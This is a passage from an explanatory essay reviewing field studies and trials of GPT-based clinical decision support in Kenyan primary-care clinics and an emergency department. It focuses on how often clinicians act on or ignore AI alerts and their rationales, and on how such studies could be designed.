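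Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its officers from January to April 2025. In the main period of the study, independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among officers with the tool. At first, these officers acted on few of its alerts. Between 35% and 40% of their visits ended with a red alert unresolved, about the same as in the other group, where the model ran but officers did not see its output. Penda reviewed the alerts and judged them generally good. It then had respected colleagues coach the officers, and showed each officer how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their peers'. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% in the other group.

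The fall in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month and 12.7% after the coaching began. The intervals overlap, and Penda also made the tool faster and adjusted its prompts during the first month, so we can't credit coaching with all of the difference. But busy officers evidently needed more than an alert with a rationale to persuade them. Korom and colleagues point out that an unresolved alert could mean that the officer had not seen it, not read it or decided against it. A resolved alert is ambiguous too, because an officer can follow the suggested action without reading the reason for it.

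In the group with the tool, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the tool had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another look at his breathing. It is unclear whether the clinician saw them, because the alerts did not yet appear reliably. In the group without the tool, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heart rate died. That patient resembled the breathless woman with the suspected embolism. The alerts had recommended a closer examination of the heart and lungs, but they were hidden from the clinician, so no rationale in them could have helped.

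Some officers complained of too many alerts. One reported that the tool flagged injections even when she had recorded that the patient was vomiting everything. She could check that alert against her own notes and dismiss it. The typical visit was 3.4 minutes longer with the tool. If the tool caused the whole difference, officers spent about an extra hour for each diagnostic error avoided, and that same hour also prevented 1.3 treatment errors.

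### The randomised trial that followed

A later trial in Penda's clinics was designed to test whether patients benefited. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. This time, the clinical officers had no added incentives to act on the alerts.

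| | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Patients whose treatment failed within 14 days | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) |
| Median length of consultation | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Adjusted odds of an appropriate recorded diagnosis | 1 | 1.74 |
| Adjusted odds of an appropriate recorded treatment plan | 1 | 1.71 |

After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial could detect a halving of the failure rate, but not a much smaller reduction. It began four days after the first study ended, so some officers in the group without the tool may have been using it the week before, which would make the difference between the groups look smaller.

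The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* opens with the improvement in recorded decisions. The ratings of those decisions are based on the officers' notes, and the software let officers copy GPT-4o's suggestions into them. The better ratings may therefore partly reflect the model's writing rather than the officers' reasoning.

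The trial's data on red alerts are more relevant to explanations. A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the officer's decision unjustified in 716 cases. Since officers fully followed the advice in only 195 cases, the panel must have considered at least 521 of the 805 departures from it unjustified.

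Officers under-relied on the alerts on a large scale, although each alert came with a rationale. Most laboratory research on explanations focuses on doctors who trust advice too much, but the more common problem in these clinics was that officers followed good advice only in part. The panel may have been too strict, since an officer may know that the clinic has run out of a drug or that the patient can't pay for a test. An alert can also recommend several things when only one matters. But such reasons would have to be very common to account for most of the 716 cases.

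### Fewer doctors opened the tool as the shift went on

*Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) tested SHAKED, a system built on several language models, in the emergency department of a large hospital. Yesil (2026) summarises the results in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*. The study followed 1,138 patients across two parallel units over four weeks, and one of the units had access to the system. Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate. The average patient stay was 4.9 hours in both units.

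Doctors' use of the system fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks. Each additional hour into a shift also lowered the odds that a doctor opened it by 28% (95% interval 17% to 38%). At that rate, a doctor who opened it for half of her patients at the start of a shift would open it for about 21% of them after four hours and 7% after eight. If the breathless woman arrived near the end of the shift, her doctor would probably never see a rationale, even if it was faithful and easy to check.

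Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue, but hours on shift don't measure fatigue directly. The department may have become more crowded as the day went on, or doctors may have taken over patients whom a colleague had already assessed. The drop over the four weeks could have happened because the novelty wore off, or because doctors sensibly judged that the system added little to routine cases. Doctors still used it selectively, and the odds of use were about three times as high for radiology consultations. The figures do show that use fell even though the outputs were nearly perfect.

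A newborn-care system in rural Kenya had better uptake. *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols* reports that health workers who received training and continued coaching used the system to manage 550 cases, and that 92% of users found it useful. Reviewers rated only 75% of its recommendations fully correct, while 99% of SHAKED's sampled outputs were rated appropriate. The two scales differ, but coaching and integration into routine work seem to matter more for use than a small difference in quality.

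The FDA assumes that professionals have too little time to examine the basis of an urgent recommendation. Judging by the emergency department's figures, a doctor under pressure may also skip the recommendation itself. A system that interrupts her with alerts avoids this, but she learns to click them away.

### What clinics can show and vignettes cannot

None of these studies in routine care randomised explanations separately from the advice. In both Penda studies, officers saw either an alert with its rationale or nothing, and in the emergency department one unit had the whole system and the other had none. The results therefore can't show whether clinicians would have done better or worse with the same advice but no reasons.

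Trials of whole workflows and records of use measure things that a vignette study leaves out. Participants in a vignette study have agreed to look at the AI's output, so the study can't show whether most doctors would have left it unopened. A vignette study also usually lasts about an hour, which is too short for alert fatigue or learning to develop. In the first Penda study, the share of visits in which the tool began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among officers who saw the alerts and hardly changed among the others. The officers may have learned better medicine from the rationales, or they may have learned what to write to avoid red alerts. Real visits are also the only setting where researchers can see whether patients recover, and where the doctor knows things about the patient that nobody has typed in.

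In a vignette study, the experimenters know the right answer and can decide how often the advice is wrong. The right answer is harder to establish for real visits. When two physicians reviewed the same Penda visit, they agreed only modestly on whether it contained a diagnostic error (a kappa of 0.23, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Wrong advice can also be rare. In the randomised trial, the panel found only 42 unsafe or inappropriate pieces of advice among 1,000 red alerts, so even a large clinical study gives few chances to see whether a rationale misleads. The officers in the clinics also did not commit to an answer before each alert in the way Schemmer and colleagues require, so the published figures don't give RAIR or RSR.

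A clinic could combine the two approaches. The software at Penda already runs the same model for every visit and controls what each officer sees, so it could show the colour and suggested action for every red alert and add the rationale for a random half of the officers. With about 660 eligible visits a day and red alerts in roughly a third of them, the network would collect some 500 inappropriate alerts in two months, enough to estimate separately how rationales affect officers' responses to good and bad advice. The main expense would be paying physicians to judge about 12,000 alerts.
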